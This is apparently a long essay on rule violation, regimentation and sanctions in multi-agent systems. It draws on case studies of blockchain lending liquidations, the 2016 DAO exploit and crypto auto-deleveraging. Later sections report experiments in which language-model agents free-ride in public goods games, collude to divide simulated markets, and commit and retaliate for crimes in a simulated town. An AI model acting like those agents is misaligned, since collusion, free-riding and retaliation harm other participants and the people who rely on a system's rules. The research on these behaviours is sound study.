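A designer who can't foresee the good results of violations can't foresee the bad ones either. Haynes and colleagues accept that behaviour emerging from agents' interactions may be helpful or harmful. In one of their examples, army officers once broke the law against duelling because other officers expected them to defend their honour, so the freedom to violate one rule let them follow a worse one.

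Self-interested agents also choose the violations that benefit them. In the courier example, the seller gains from the forbidden move whether or not the buyer does, so the designer can't judge from the seller's eagerness whether the move is a good idea. This is a serious problem for the third step of the argument, which depends on violations that benefit everyone.

A defender can reply that good and bad surprises don't have to count equally. If an institution can void a harmful act, make the violator pay for it or expel the violator afterwards, it limits the damage and keeps the benefit of the good surprises. This reply is convincing for a badly priced auction lot but much less so for harm that nobody can undo, where the worst result matters more than a possible good surprise. Suppose a failed delivery left the buyer with −300 instead of −3, perhaps because the parcel contained medicine.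 Without a fine, leaving the courier option open would then raise the expected total only if *p* were above 98%.

### Would a better rule remove the need to violate?

Every example of a useful violation suggests a way the designer could have written the rule so that nobody needed to break it. The park could fit its entrance with removable bollards and give the ambulance service a key. The marketplace could suspend its list of carriers during a strike.

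Bench-Capon and Modgil answer that nobody can list all the exceptions to a rule. They borrow an old example from artificial intelligence, the rule that birds can fly. Penguins, ostriches, sick birds and birds with their feet set in concrete can't, and somebody can always add to the list. The same is true of the vehicles that may need to enter the park, which include ambulances, fire engines and perhaps a crane to lift a fallen tree off someone.

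Bench-Capon and Modgil also suggest that violating rules is one way people discover exceptions to them. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that people mostly follow simple learned principles, but sometimes have to think through a hard case from the beginning and then keep the answer in a simple form for later use. Bench-Capon and Modgil see a similar process in how American law developed the automobile exception to the constitutional limits on searches, which lets police search a car without a warrant in some circumstances.

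Operators can also learn from a regimented system, because its software can record the actions it refuses. If fifty sellers tried to book the same unlisted courier in one week, the marketplace's operator would have good reason to review the rule. But the record would not show whether the cameras would have arrived. *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proposes logging some disobedience as a signal for reform, even while punishing it.

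Exemptions are another way to get flexibility without violation. In Fornara and Colombetti's model, the creditor of a norm can excuse an agent from it in a particular case, much as a buyer can release a seller from a contract. This would work well for the courier, since a marketplace employee could approve the booking within an hour or so, but it would work badly in the heart attack case if the park keeper had gone home with the key.

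Some outcomes that seem unforeseeable could have been planned for. Bench-Capon and Modgil retell the fable of the ant and the grasshopper with a contract in which the ant promises to pay the grasshopper for a summer of entertainment. The harvest then fails. If the ant is forced to pay, it will starve, and if it violates the contract, the grasshopper will starve. They note that the contract was arguably foolhardy, because both could have foreseen a bad harvest. A clause covering bad harvests would have done more good than the freedom to break the contract.

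So the objection works against almost any single example once it is known, but not against the next case, which nobody has thought of yet. How much that matters depends on how quickly someone can change the rule or grant an exemption, and on what the agents lose while they wait.

### When other agents rely on the rule

A rule is useful partly because others can rely on it when they plan. Suppose the camera buyer can stay away from the marketplace, which gives the buyer and the seller 2 each. Under forced compliance, the buyer expects 5 and joins. If sellers are free to use any courier and *p* is 0.4, the buyer expects 11 × 0.4 − 3 = 1.4 and stays away. The total falls to 4. It would have been 8.8 if the buyer had joined anyway, so in this example the loss of trust lowers the total more than the violations do.

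A fine of 2.5 with informed sellers avoids the problem. The buyer then gets 8 when the courier is reliable and 5 otherwise, for an expected 6.2, and so has good reason to join. The objection from reliance is therefore much stronger against free violation than against sanctions that work. If the sanctions don't work, or the buyer doesn't believe they do, the buyer still stays away.

Bench-Capon and Modgil's main example has the same structure. A driver in Britain, where the rule is to keep left, comes up behind a stationary obstacle while another car approaches in the opposite lane. Each driver can continue, slow down, stop, change lane or mount the pavement, which makes 25 joint actions. In ten of them the first driver stays in lane without stopping and hits the obstacle. In five the first driver stops, which is safe but leaves the driver stuck behind the obstacle. The remaining ten break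 the rule. If the first driver moves into the other lane and the approaching car continues or only slows down, the two cars collide head-on.

Breaking the keep-left rule can be the best choice, but only if the other driver, who has been relying on everyone to follow it, cooperates. Real traffic codes let drivers pass an obstacle when the way is clear, so this violates only the example's simplified rule. Bench-Capon and Modgil want agents to weigh the values a rule serves, here the progress and safety of everyone on the road, before deciding whether and how to break it. They think sanctions can make matters worse, because the threat of punishment discourages violations that an agent ought to commit. A fine above 3 had the same effect on the honest seller.

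Simulations give the objection some support. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (2024), simulated agents gathered apples in an environment that deteriorated unless somebody cleaned it. Groups that shared norms tended to collect more in total. Once agents fulfilled their cleaning obligations, more apples grew and the total reward kept rising. Some of the norms had weaker effects, and norms can also be harmful, according to the paper. These results show the value of having rules that others follow, but not the value of forcing agents to follow them.

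In *Noe*, Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2021) simulated agents that could choose to violate a norm. Agents complied more often when they considered the emotional responses that compliance and violation would provoke, and the welfare of the whole society improved. The freedom to violate did not prevent cooperation, which is encouraging for designers who want to leave agents free. But welfare rose alongside compliance, so the experiment does not support the idea that violations themselves produce better results.

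### Evidence that violations have helped

A direct test of the argument would run the same agents through the same unexpected events twice, once able to break the rules and once not, and compare how everyone fared. The traffic simulations that researchers cite for the benefits of rule-breaking fall well short of such a test.

The clearest case comes from *Traffic Simulation at Junction* (Doniec, Espié and colleagues, 2006). In its example, two vehicles coming from opposite directions both turn left at a junction, and the rule is that they drive round each other. If both are trucks, obeying the rule leaves them stuck, and breaking it could free them. But the paper mentions the trucks only to explain why drivers sometimes have to ignore the highway code, and a special rule for trucks would also solve the problem.

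Their simulation partly supports the opposite view. They gave each simulated driver a realistic mixture of reasons for going first, including the highway code, speed, position and impatience. In heavy traffic, these drivers blocked one another in the middle of the junction, and deadlocks rose quickly as traffic grew denser. Doniec and colleagues then let each driver predict the effects of its possible actions and discard any that would lead to a deadlock. Nearly all the deadlocks disappeared, even though drivers could still break the highway code.

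In terms of the graph, each driver now deleted some of its own transitions, choosing them by their consequences instead of by the rule. This is an interesting alternative to regimentation for agents that can predict well. However, the experiment compared rule-breakers who looked ahead with rule-breakers who didn't. It had no run in which every driver obeyed the code, so we can't tell from these results whether the freedom to break it improved the traffic.

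Other traffic research uses violations to make simulated drivers behave as variously as real ones, as Lacroix, Mathieu and Kemeny (2009) do in *The Use of Norms Violations to Model Agents Behavioral Variety*. Letting drivers speed and cut corners can make a simulation more realistic without making the drivers any better off.

*Regulation of Open Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mashayekhi, 2016) describes Silk, a system tested on a simulated intersection. A central program watches the cars and issues two kinds of rules. Laws are unbreakable and exclude certain undesirable events, such as collisions. Norms are recommendations for avoiding conflicts, and each car decides whether to follow them. Over time the cars settled on shared norms that resolved their conflicts, which shows that agents can arrive at workable behaviour when the designer forces only part of it. The study does not show that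 ignoring a good recommendation ever improved traffic, and Silk relies on unbreakable laws for the events that the designer least wants to risk.

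## What happened when financial contracts enforced themselves?

Loans on public blockchains are a large trial of forced performance with real money. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in agreement, with no single owner. Some blockchains run programs called smart contracts. *An Empirical Study of DeFi Liquidations* (Qin, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain as an account controlled by a program that nobody can change. Anyone can use it without giving a name, and many users rely on trading bots. As in the camera marketplace, the participants are strangers with private goals and code. But here the goods are entries in the record itself, so software can move them without anyone's help.

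### How a loan collects itself

Because a lender can't sue an anonymous borrower, lending contracts require collateral, a deposit normally worth more than the loan. The electronic fish auction similarly required buyers to have credit before they could bid.

In MakerDAO, a lending system on Ethereum, a borrower deposits ether, Ethereum's currency, in a "vault" and receives Dai, a token designed to stay worth one US dollar. The ether must remain worth at least 150% of the debt. Suppose ether costs $194, and a borrower deposits 10 ether and takes out 1,000 Dai. The vault satisfies the rule until the price falls below $150. If the price drops to $130, the rules in force in early 2020 worked like this:

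1. A price feed, called an oracle, reports the new price to the contract.
2. Any user can now start an auction of the collateral. The borrower can't refuse.
3. Traders called keepers bid in Dai for all 10 ether. They outbid one another until somebody offers the full amount due, which is the debt plus a 13% penalty, or 1,130 Dai.
4. The keepers then compete by accepting less ether for the same 1,130 Dai. Suppose the lowest offer is 9 ether.
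5. The winner pays 1,130 Dai for ether worth $1,170. The borrower gets the last ether back and keeps the 1,000 Dai.

The contract has now repaid the debt for the borrower, but it depends on outsiders for the price and the bids. It gets the price only from the oracle. It can open an auction, which makes the auction causable in the terms of runtime enforcement, but it cannot make anyone bid, so the bids are only observable.

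Other lenders, such as Aave and Compound, skip the auction and sell the collateral at a fixed discount. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a user deposits 3 ether at $3,500 each and borrows $8,400, the most that the rules allow. When the price falls to $3,300, the limit drops to $7,920. A trader can then repay half the loan, $4,200, and take ether worth $4,620, leaving the borrower $420 poorer. The borrower could have brought the loan back within the limit by repaying $480, but the rules don't guarantee any time to do so. Qin and colleagues conclude that fixed discounts favour the traders, because the contracts let them buy more collateral than necessary.

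### MakerDAO in March 2020

On 12 March 2020, during the market panic at the start of the coronavirus pandemic, ether fell 43% in one day, from $194 to $111. *What Really Happened To MakerDAO?*, an analysis by the blockchain-data firm Glassnode, reports that users then rushed to move their money. Ethereum can process only a limited number of transactions at a time, so users competed by offering higher fees, and the average fee rose more than sixfold.

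The congestion first delayed the oracle. MakerDAO's feed still showed ether at $166 when it was trading at around $130, which gave some borrowers time to add collateral or repay. When the feed caught up, the reported price fell by more than 20% in a single step. Some borrowers had set up services to rescue their vaults automatically when the price reached a certain level, such as $155, but the reported price skipped past those levels and the vaults went to auction anyway.

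MakerDAO's own post-mortem, *The Market Collapse of March 12-13, 2020* (2020), counts about 1,200 vaults and 4,447 auctions. Only about four keepers were active. The one belonging to the Maker Foundation, which supported the project, had technical trouble and couldn't bid for several hours. Another ran out of Dai, which had become so scarce that it traded as high as $1.13. The other two bid barely above zero.

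Normally a rival would have beaten such bids at once. CoinDesk's *For DeFi's Sake, Maker Should Take Blame for Black Thursday Losses* explains that the highest bid won if nobody beat it within ten minutes. With rivals out of Dai or stuck in the queue, ten minutes often passed without a higher bid. The firm Blocknative, quoted by the news site ForkLog, found that zero bids won 1,462 of 3,994 auctions and took $8.32 million of collateral in about twelve hours. That is about $5,700 per winning bid, roughly the value of a full lot of 50 ether near the day's low.

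In the example above, someone who bid zero would have taken all 10 ether. The borrower would have lost the ether they should have got back, and MakerDAO would have had 1,000 Dai in circulation with nothing backing it. Across the system, the shortfall was about 5.4 million Dai. To cover it, the system created and sold new MKR, a token used to vote on MakerDAO's rules, as those rules provided. Existing MKR holders bore the loss because the new tokens diluted their holdings. By 29 March the system had sold 20,980 new MKR for 5.3 million Dai.

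Comparing the gap with the $8.32 million suggests, very roughly, that borrowers lost another $3 million, less the penalties they would have owed anyway. The largest vault alone lost about 35,000 ether, according to Glassnode, though part of that had secured debt the borrower no longer had to repay. Qin and colleagues estimate that the keepers who bought MakerDAO's collateral made $13.13 million that month, about a fifth of all such profit across four lending platforms in two years.

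Most of the fault lay in the auction rule. The designers wanted a fair price, but the contract required only a highest bid, so a bid of zero could win if it was the only one. In WhyEnf's example, giving a zero to an unreviewed conference paper would likewise satisfy the rule without serving its purpose. A forced sale at a fixed discount could not have produced a price of zero. Among the four platforms, only MakerDAO shows an unusual jump in profits that month.

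A penalty probably could not have replaced the forced sale either, because an anonymous borrower who already has the Dai can keep it and abandon the collateral once the collateral is worth less than the debt. Waiting for the price to recover on 12 March, as a patient lender might have done, would have risked other people's money.

Voters repaired the auction first. They raised the maximum lot from 50 to 500 ether, so that selling 35,000 ether would take 70 auctions instead of 700, and gave rivals more time to bid. MakerDAO later replaced the rising auction, in which a bid of zero won if nobody else bid, with a falling one. As *StableSims* (2022) describes it, the price starts high, at a level based on the oracle, and drops until somebody buys. If it drops too far before anyone buys, the collateral stays unsold and a keeper has to restart the auction at a fresh price.

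MakerDAO had an override, an emergency shutdown of the entire system, but the community rejected it as too drastic. Voters could also change the auction rules, but not quickly enough to stop the first zero bids. MakerDAO later listed tools for freezing liquidations among the things to work on. A freeze of even a few hours might have saved much of the collateral, but the price could have fallen further in the meantime.

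### The DAO and the fork

MakerDAO's repairs applied only to later auctions, and those who had won with bids of zero kept their ether. Four years earlier, Ethereum's users had to decide whether to reverse a completed transfer.

The DAO, short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract. In the spring of 2016, investors sent it roughly a seventh of all existing ether in return for tokens that let them vote on what to fund. Under its published terms, the code overrode any description of it in words. An investor who disagreed with the others could leave by "splitting", which moved their share into a new fund with the same code.

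The split procedure did things in the wrong order:

1. It moved the investor's share of the ether to the new fund.
2. It sent the investor any rewards due. If the investor's account was itself a smart contract, this payment set that contract's program running.
3. Only then did it reduce the investor's balance to zero.

A program triggered at the second step could request another split. Because the balance still showed the full share, the fund would move the same amount again. An investor with a share of 100 ether who repeated this thirty times would move 3,000 ether. On 17 June 2016, somebody used this method to move about 3.6 million ether, worth about $50 million or more.

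The code permitted every step the attacker took, and the terms put the code first. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker called the ether a legitimate reward for using a feature of the contract. If the code is the only rule, nobody can violate it, and the letter is right. The investors could object only by appealing to a norm outside the code, such as the understanding that each of them could withdraw a share only once. That objection relies on Jones and Sergot's distinction between what happens and what ought to happen, which the system's terms left no room for.

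The code also prevented a new fund from paying out its ether for several weeks, which gave the community some time. Volunteers used the same flaw to move most of the remaining ether out of reach of imitators. The software could not distinguish their withdrawals from the attacker's, although the volunteers were trying to protect the investors.

Developers first proposed that the computers running Ethereum refuse any transaction involving the stolen ether. They dropped this plan when researchers found that it would expose the network to attack. The alternative was a "hard fork", a change to Ethereum's rules that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the fork on 20 July 2016. A minority refused and kept adding to the old record, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker's withdrawal still stands.

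The immediate fault was again a badly written rule, since swapping the second and third steps would have blocked the attack. But the designers had also put an enormous sum under code they couldn't pause, so the only way to override it was to change the rules of the entire blockchain. Opponents of the fork feared the precedent. People had trusted Ethereum because nobody could reverse a contract, and now a majority had reversed one for a fund in which many of them had invested, which they were unlikely to do for the victim of a small theft.

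The choice was possible only because of the delay of several weeks. A keeper who won a MakerDAO auction could collect the ether and sell it the same day, and a later vote could then have returned the ether only by taking it from whoever had bought it.

### Closing the winners' positions in October 2025

Automatic execution can also take from people who owe nothing. In October 2025, this happened on a large scale on exchanges for perpetual futures, which are bets on a coin's price with no end date. Some of these exchanges are companies running their own software, while others, such as Hyperliquid, combine a blockchain with some central control.

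*Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who deposits $1,000 and takes a $10,000 position that gains if the price rises. A 10% fall would use up the deposit, so the exchange closes the position after a 9% fall, without asking the trader. If the price drops 12% before the exchange can act, the loss is $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short. An insurance fund covers such gaps. When the fund runs out, the exchange closes profitable positions on the other side of the market and uses part of their gains to cover the shortfall, a step called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges start with the traders who have the highest profit multiplied by leverage (position size divided by deposit).

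When an exchange closes a trader's winning position, the trader can lose more than the profit on it. Suppose a trader owns $100,000 of ether and has bet the same amount on its price falling, so that gains and losses cancel out. If the exchange closes the bet, a further 10% fall costs the trader $10,000. The law firm Seward & Kissel's *Gone in 60 Seconds* warns that such a closure can lead to the rest of a perfectly hedged portfolio being liquidated.

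On 10 October 2025 the US government announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, and cryptocurrency prices fell sharply. Bitcoin dropped more than 14% from that day's high, according to CoinShares' *Billions in liquidations*. *Explainable Patterns in Cryptocurrency Microstructure* (2026) reports that exchanges closed over $19 billion of leveraged positions within 24 hours. The true total is probably higher. According to the industry site Proof of Talk, *Cryptoasset service providers as financial intermediaries* (Garcia Ocampo, Goodrich and Lovicu, 2026) treats $19 billion as a lower bound because exchanges limit how many liquidations they report each second.

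On Hyperliquid, auto-deleveraging closed $2.1 billion of positions in 12 minutes. Chitra, who works at the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet, estimated that about $654 million of those closures, nearly a third, weren't needed to cover the shortfall, and that Hyperliquid cost winning traders $45 million to $52 million more than necessary. Seven weeks later, the value of open positions on Hyperliquid was still down by almost half, while Binance and another rival had recovered. Some traders blamed the closures, though the figures alone can't show why people left.

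A better formula would have reduced these losses but not removed them, so the rule was again partly at fault. Chitra proves that no rule for auto-deleveraging can always keep the exchange solvent, protect its revenue and treat traders fairly. Some closures were also based on poor information. Seward & Kissel point to a price feed that relied on a single source and suggest that an index of several exchanges might have changed the outcome. Compound had a similar problem in November 2020, when an irregular price for Dai set off a wave of liquidations and let traders make $8.38 million, by Qin and colleagues' count.

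Forced performance itself, however, causes part of the damage. Each forced sale pushes the price down a little, which can put the next borrower over the limit. Contracts that each protect a lender can therefore make a crash worse when thousands of them trigger sales at once. Stock exchanges interrupt such spirals with circuit breakers, which halt trading after a sharp fall. FTI Consulting's *The Crypto Crash of October 2025* lists circuit breakers among the safeguards that traditional markets built after their crashes, and contrasts these safeguards with the inconsistent practices of cryptocurrency exchanges.

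### What automatic execution makes possible

These failures stand out partly because the contracts usually work. Qin and colleagues counted 28,138 liquidations on four platforms over two years, involving $807 million of collateral. Lending contracts held almost $40 billion when they wrote. Borrowers and lenders who would never have met, and could not have sued each other, made these loans without checking anyone's honesty.

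The alternative is to trust somebody with discretion. Customers of the exchange FTX trusted it to look after their collateral, but in 2022 it emerged that FTX had used the money for other purposes, at a cost of billions of dollars. On a blockchain, users can check for themselves where the collateral is. Clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in traditional markets, also share out losses when a member defaults, but Chitra notes that they generally do so by hand and settle disputes in court. This leaves room for judgement and can be slow.

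Discretion also raises the question of whose interests count. After March 2020, many MakerDAO users wanted the borrowers to be compensated. One proposal was to create and sell more MKR, which would have diluted the holdings of the people who voted on such decisions. Glassnode quotes a user who thought this sounded a lot like the traditional system that blockchain finance was supposed to disrupt.

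The crash of 4–5 December 2026 shows how well forced liquidation can now work. Amid reports of advances in encryption at AI laboratories, a joint warning from government agencies and companies about digital security set off a sell-off that wiped out $203 billion of market value in 24 hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *Crypto collapse wipes out $200 billion in a day*). More than 500,000 traders faced liquidation. On Aave, traders repaid $399.1 million of other people's debts within twelve hours, leaving less than one dollar of loans uncovered, according to figures from the risk firm LlamaRisk in CoinLab's *Aave clears record $399M in liquidations with under $1 of bad debt* (2026). On the version of Aave that LlamaRisk timed, the median liquidation came 12 seconds after the loan crossed its limit. This speed protected lenders but gave borrowers who could have repaid almost no time to do so.

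## Can penalties replace force among software agents?

Lending contracts on a blockchain seize collateral because lenders have no other way to make an anonymous borrower repay. A marketplace operator often has more options. If it knows who its participants are, it can fine, suspend or expel an agent, or publish the agent's record, so it can leave the agent free to break a rule. Whether the agent then complies depends on what it expects to gain and lose.

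### How large must a penalty be?

Suppose a seller in the camera marketplace can gain 30 by describing a scratched lens as perfect, and the marketplace catches one such seller in four. With a penalty of 100, the seller expects to lose 25 and still comes out 5 ahead. Cheating stops paying only when the penalty reaches 120. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, write the condition for deterrence as

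*pS* ≥ Δπ

where *p* is the probability that a violation leads to a sanction, *S* the expected loss from the sanction, and Δπ the gain from the violation. They apply it to companies that collude, but the same arithmetic works for any agent that weighs gains against losses.

| Chance of a sanction | Smallest penalty that deters a gain of 30 | Smallest penalty that deters a gain of 300 |
|---|---|---|
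| 90% | 33 | 333 |
| 50% | 60 | 600 |
| 25% | 120 | 1,200 |
| 5% | 600 | 6,000 |

The operator sets the penalty and can estimate the chance of detection by auditing a sample of sales. But it can't observe the gain from a violation, because the agents' goals are hidden. A seller with one scratched camera may gain 30, while a seller about to leave the business with a box of them may gain 300. An agent that a rival marketplace sent to drive buyers away might not mind losing money.

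Fornara and Colombetti argue that sanctions can deter agents even when nobody knows what the agents value, as long as the agents can reason about sanctions. That is plausible if the sanction deprives the agent of something it values, but the designer still wouldn't know how large to make the sanction.

Setting a very high penalty to be safe has its own problems. A seller with a deposit of 200 can't lose much more than 200 and the value of future sales, however large the penalty. Inspectors also make mistakes. If they wrongly penalise an honest seller with probability *q*, honest sellers face an expected cost too, and the condition becomes (*p* − *q*)*S* ≥ Δπ. With *p* at 25% and *q* at 5%, deterring a gain of 30 takes a penalty of 150, which costs an honest seller 7.50 per sale on average. Deterring a gain of 300 takes a penalty of 1,500, which costs an honest seller 75 per sale on average,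 and few would stay. A very high penalty would also deter the useful violations that a well-chosen fine can allow.

### What the violator must do and what others may do

Deterrence is only one purpose of sanctions. Fornara and Colombetti also want them to compensate those who lost out, keep dangerous agents away and get the system working again. They divide sanctions into two kinds according to who has to act:

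- An active sanction, or a-sanction, is something the violator must do to make up for the violation, such as paying a fine.
- A passive sanction, or p-sanction, is something that other agents gain the authority to do to the violator, such as lowering its public reputation.

The Dutch auction norm described earlier uses both active and passive sanctions. The auctioneer's fine is active, while the new price announcement and the loss of reputation are passive. Other passive sanctions include taking away an agent's authority to perform certain actions, changing its role and expelling it. In a contract, the injured party may also gain the right not to fulfil its own obligations.

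In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) add the option of restricting what an AI agent can do, for example by cutting off its access to tools, shared memory or communication channels. They also suggest negative rewards for agents that are still learning. An outside operator can restrict access to its own tools but can't change how somebody else trains an agent.

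In Fornara and Colombetti's model, the system tracks each duty by moving a commitment from one state to another. Suppose a buyer asks a seller to deliver a camera by Friday. If the seller misses the deadline, it must pay €100 within one month or €200 within two months, and the buyer may lower its rating. The commitment can then pass through these states:

1. **Unset.** The buyer has made the request, but the seller hasn't accepted it.
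2. **Pending.** The seller has accepted. A commitment that comes from a norm starts here, because it doesn't need the agent's consent. The buyer can still cancel it.
3. **Fulfilled** or **violated.** The commitment becomes fulfilled if the camera arrives by Friday. Otherwise it becomes violated, and the system authorises the buyer to lower the seller's rating.
4. **Extinguished** or **irrecoverable.** A violated commitment becomes extinguished if the seller pays €100 in the first month or €200 by the end of the second. If two months pass without either payment, it becomes irrecoverable.

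Fornara and Colombetti list the smaller and larger fines as alternative ways to extinguish the same violation. If the larger fine were instead a punishment for not paying the smaller one, the system would have to detect a second violation and link it to the first. The buyer's decision about the rating doesn't affect the commitment's state, because the seller isn't responsible for what the buyer does.

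Declaring a commitment irrecoverable does not collect the money owed. An active sanction relies on the cooperation of an agent that has already broken a rule, so the operator needs a sanction that works without the violator's help, such as expulsion or a deduction from a deposit.

### Who punishes the punisher?

Passive sanctions rely on other agents, which may not act. A designer can oblige them to, but they can violate that obligation too. Yan and colleagues illustrate this with a short program about two agents, Alice and Bob. Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and isn't in an emergency, the program calls for a fine, and Bob has two seconds to impose it. If Bob doesn't, the program calls for his removal from the system, but it obliges no agent to remove him. A third agent could have that duty, but then a fourth would have to watch the third, and so on.

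Fornara and Colombetti let the designer decide where this chain stops, which may mean leaving some violations unpunished. For violations that must always have consequences, they assign the punishment to the system itself. The system makes no decisions of its own, so it can't choose to overlook a violation and needs no supervisor. They recommend running it on several computers, because a single one could become a bottleneck.

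This solution applies regimentation to the penalty instead of the deadline. The seller can still miss the deadline, but nobody can then prevent its rating from falling. Penalties therefore replace force only in part, because guaranteeing them requires software that imposes them automatically.

Cost is a further obstacle if participants have to do the punishing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, studied whether language models would pay to sanction one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplied the pool by 1.6 and divided it equally among the agents. If all seven contributed everything, each received 32 tokens, but an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it put in. Each agent therefore did best by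 contributing nothing while the others contributed, which is known as free-riding.

Before each round, the agents chose between a group with sanctions and one without. Members of the group with sanctions got 20 extra tokens. They could spend one token either to give another member one token or to take three away. An agent that contributed nothing instead of 20 tokens saved about 15.4, so the other six could make free-riding unprofitable by spending one token each on punishment. But each of the six would save a token by leaving the punishment to the others.

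| Model | Mean contribution, out of 20 | Share of free riders | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 0% | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 29.5% | 70.5% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51.4% | 47.6% | 0.08 |
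| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The table counts an agent as a free rider in any round where it contributed five tokens or fewer. The o1 and o3-mini models, which reason at length before answering, generally contributed less than the others. One explanation from o1-mini was that its group had no way to enforce cooperation, so the model should contribute nothing.

Sanctions may not have produced the cooperation, because the agents chose their own groups and cooperative models may have preferred the one with sanctions. Llama, the most cooperative model, gave about 17 rewards for every punishment, and GPT-4o hardly punished at all. The threat of losing tokens may have had some effect, but actual punishment can't explain why these models contributed. Two of the reasoning models, o1-preview and o3-mini at high effort, played only one run.

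Later experiments give conflicting results on whether punishment increases cooperation. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that adding a punishment stage didn't increase cooperation for models of any size tested, partly because agents that contributed more also attracted more punishment. The paper describes this as a secondary observation that needs replication. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports the opposite for a model that developers were training with rewards for group results. Between two training stages, the model's contributions fell from 81% to 31% of the endowment without punishment, but stayed between 94% and 97% with it.

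The reasoning models in Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' study are also old. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) found that newer ones, including Claude 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2, adjusted more to a partner's strategy than models without such reasoning did. Small changes in presentation can also matter. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, swapped the order in which a game listed two actions, and one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. A single game therefore cannot establish how language models in general respond to sanctions.

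### Fines for simulated companies

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested a system that imposes sanctions automatically. In their January 2026 study, two language-model agents ran competing companies that made the same two products. In each round, both chose how much of each product to make, and prices fell as total output rose, a setup known as a Cournot market. The agents had instructions to maximise profit and couldn't talk to each other.

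Each company could make one product for $40 and the other for $50, with the costs reversed for its rival. The experiment that this study tried to replicate set the price of each product at 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is its total output. A competing company makes about 47 units of its cheaper product and 27 of the other, and earns about $1,444 a round. If the companies collude by dividing the market, each makes 60 units of its cheaper product and none of the other. The price buyers pay then rises from about $63 to $70, and each company earns $1,800 a round, about $356 more than when they compete.

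The study compared three sets of rules:

- Under the first, the agents received no rules about competition.
- Under the second, their instructions included a written prohibition on collusion, dividing the market and restricting output, with a warning that somebody might be monitoring them.
- Under the third, software checked the public record of each round for signs of collusion. It first issued a warning, then fined the company 35%, 75% or 100% of its profits for the round, with a minimum of $200. It could also suspend a company for several rounds. Every round, a notice told both companies their status and how to return to good standing.

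Under the deterrence condition, a fine of 35% on a profit of $1,800, or $630, outweighs a gain of $356 if the chance of being fined is at least 56%. The required chance falls to 26% for a fine of 75% of profits and to 20% for a fine of 100%. Software that reads the full public record every round can plausibly reach those rates.

The study measured collusion by how much each company specialised in one product and how far one company dominated each product's market. It compared both figures with what ordinary competition would produce. In the example above, complete division raises specialisation by 267% and market concentration by 86%, which places the example in the most severe of five tiers. The table gives the main thresholds and the share of runs that reached each tier. A run could also count as strong or severe if both measures were fairly high.

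| Tier | Specialisation above the competitive level | Concentration above the competitive level | No rules | Written prohibition | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, none | none | none | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1, mild | any | any | 11.1% | 11.1% | 47.8% |
| 2, moderate | over 25% | over 15% | 17.8% | 20.0% | 27.8% |
| 3, strong | over 75% | over 50% | 21.1% | 24.4% | 18.9% |
| 4, severe | over 150% | over 80% | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

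Each percentage comes from 90 runs, 15 for each of six combinations of models. Three combinations paired a model with itself (GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast or Gemini 2.5 Flash), and three paired two different models. Sanctions lowered the average tier in all six. The written prohibition had no reliable effect, lowering Grok's average from 3.20 to 2.40 but raising GPT-5 Mini's from 2.93 to 3.60.

The threat of penalties alone did not stop companies from breaking the rule. Over the 90 runs with sanctions, the software issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and only nine runs had none. Companies often broke the rule, paid the fine and then changed their behavior. A marketplace that relied on penalties in this way would have to tolerate frequent violations.

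It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the fines. The notices repeatedly advised companies to diversify across products, and the study had no condition with notices but no fines. The software checked for the same specialisation and concentration that the study used to measure success, so a company could have satisfied both by spreading its production without competing any harder. Total profits fell by 16%, but partly because of the fines themselves. The agents also had few ways to hide what they were doing, since there were only two companies and no private messages. Even so, the large drop in severe collusion, from 45 runs to 5, makes a good case for attaching consequences to a rule instead of just writing it down.

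### Sanctions against prevention in a simulated town

The companies in the Cournot market had instructions to maximise profit, so a fine took away what they were pursuing. In an open system, the designer can't assume that agents want what a fine takes away. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) compared sanctions with regimentation in a simulated town whose inhabitants can punch, intimidate and rob one another and set fire to buildings. They ran all the agents on a Grok model because an earlier simulation with Grok had been especially violent.

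The software prevented all crime when it refused every criminal action, blocking 341 attempts in 18 runs. When it allowed crimes, sanctioning offenders afterwards had no visible effect on them. In one study, the median time between a sanction and the same agent's next crime was one hour of game time. A single agent committed at least 86% of the crimes in every run and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Offenders also retaliated against the agents that had reported them.

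Better evidence helped somewhat. With a signed record of every action, the system could prove 92% of victims' reports, compared with 42% when it relied on witnesses. Crime was lower with the record in four of five matched pairs of runs, and the reduction came from agents other than the main offender.

These results fit the deterrence condition. Raising *p* can discourage an agent that has something to lose, but it does nothing if *S* is close to zero when measured against the agent's own goals. The main offender's prompt had instigated its behaviour, and nothing suggests that the sanctions interfered with the goals the prompt set. The results don't show that sanctions fail against language models in general, because one model and one offender dominated them. Two of the study's authors designed the record-keeping protocol it tested, although they registered their plans in advance and reported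 every run.

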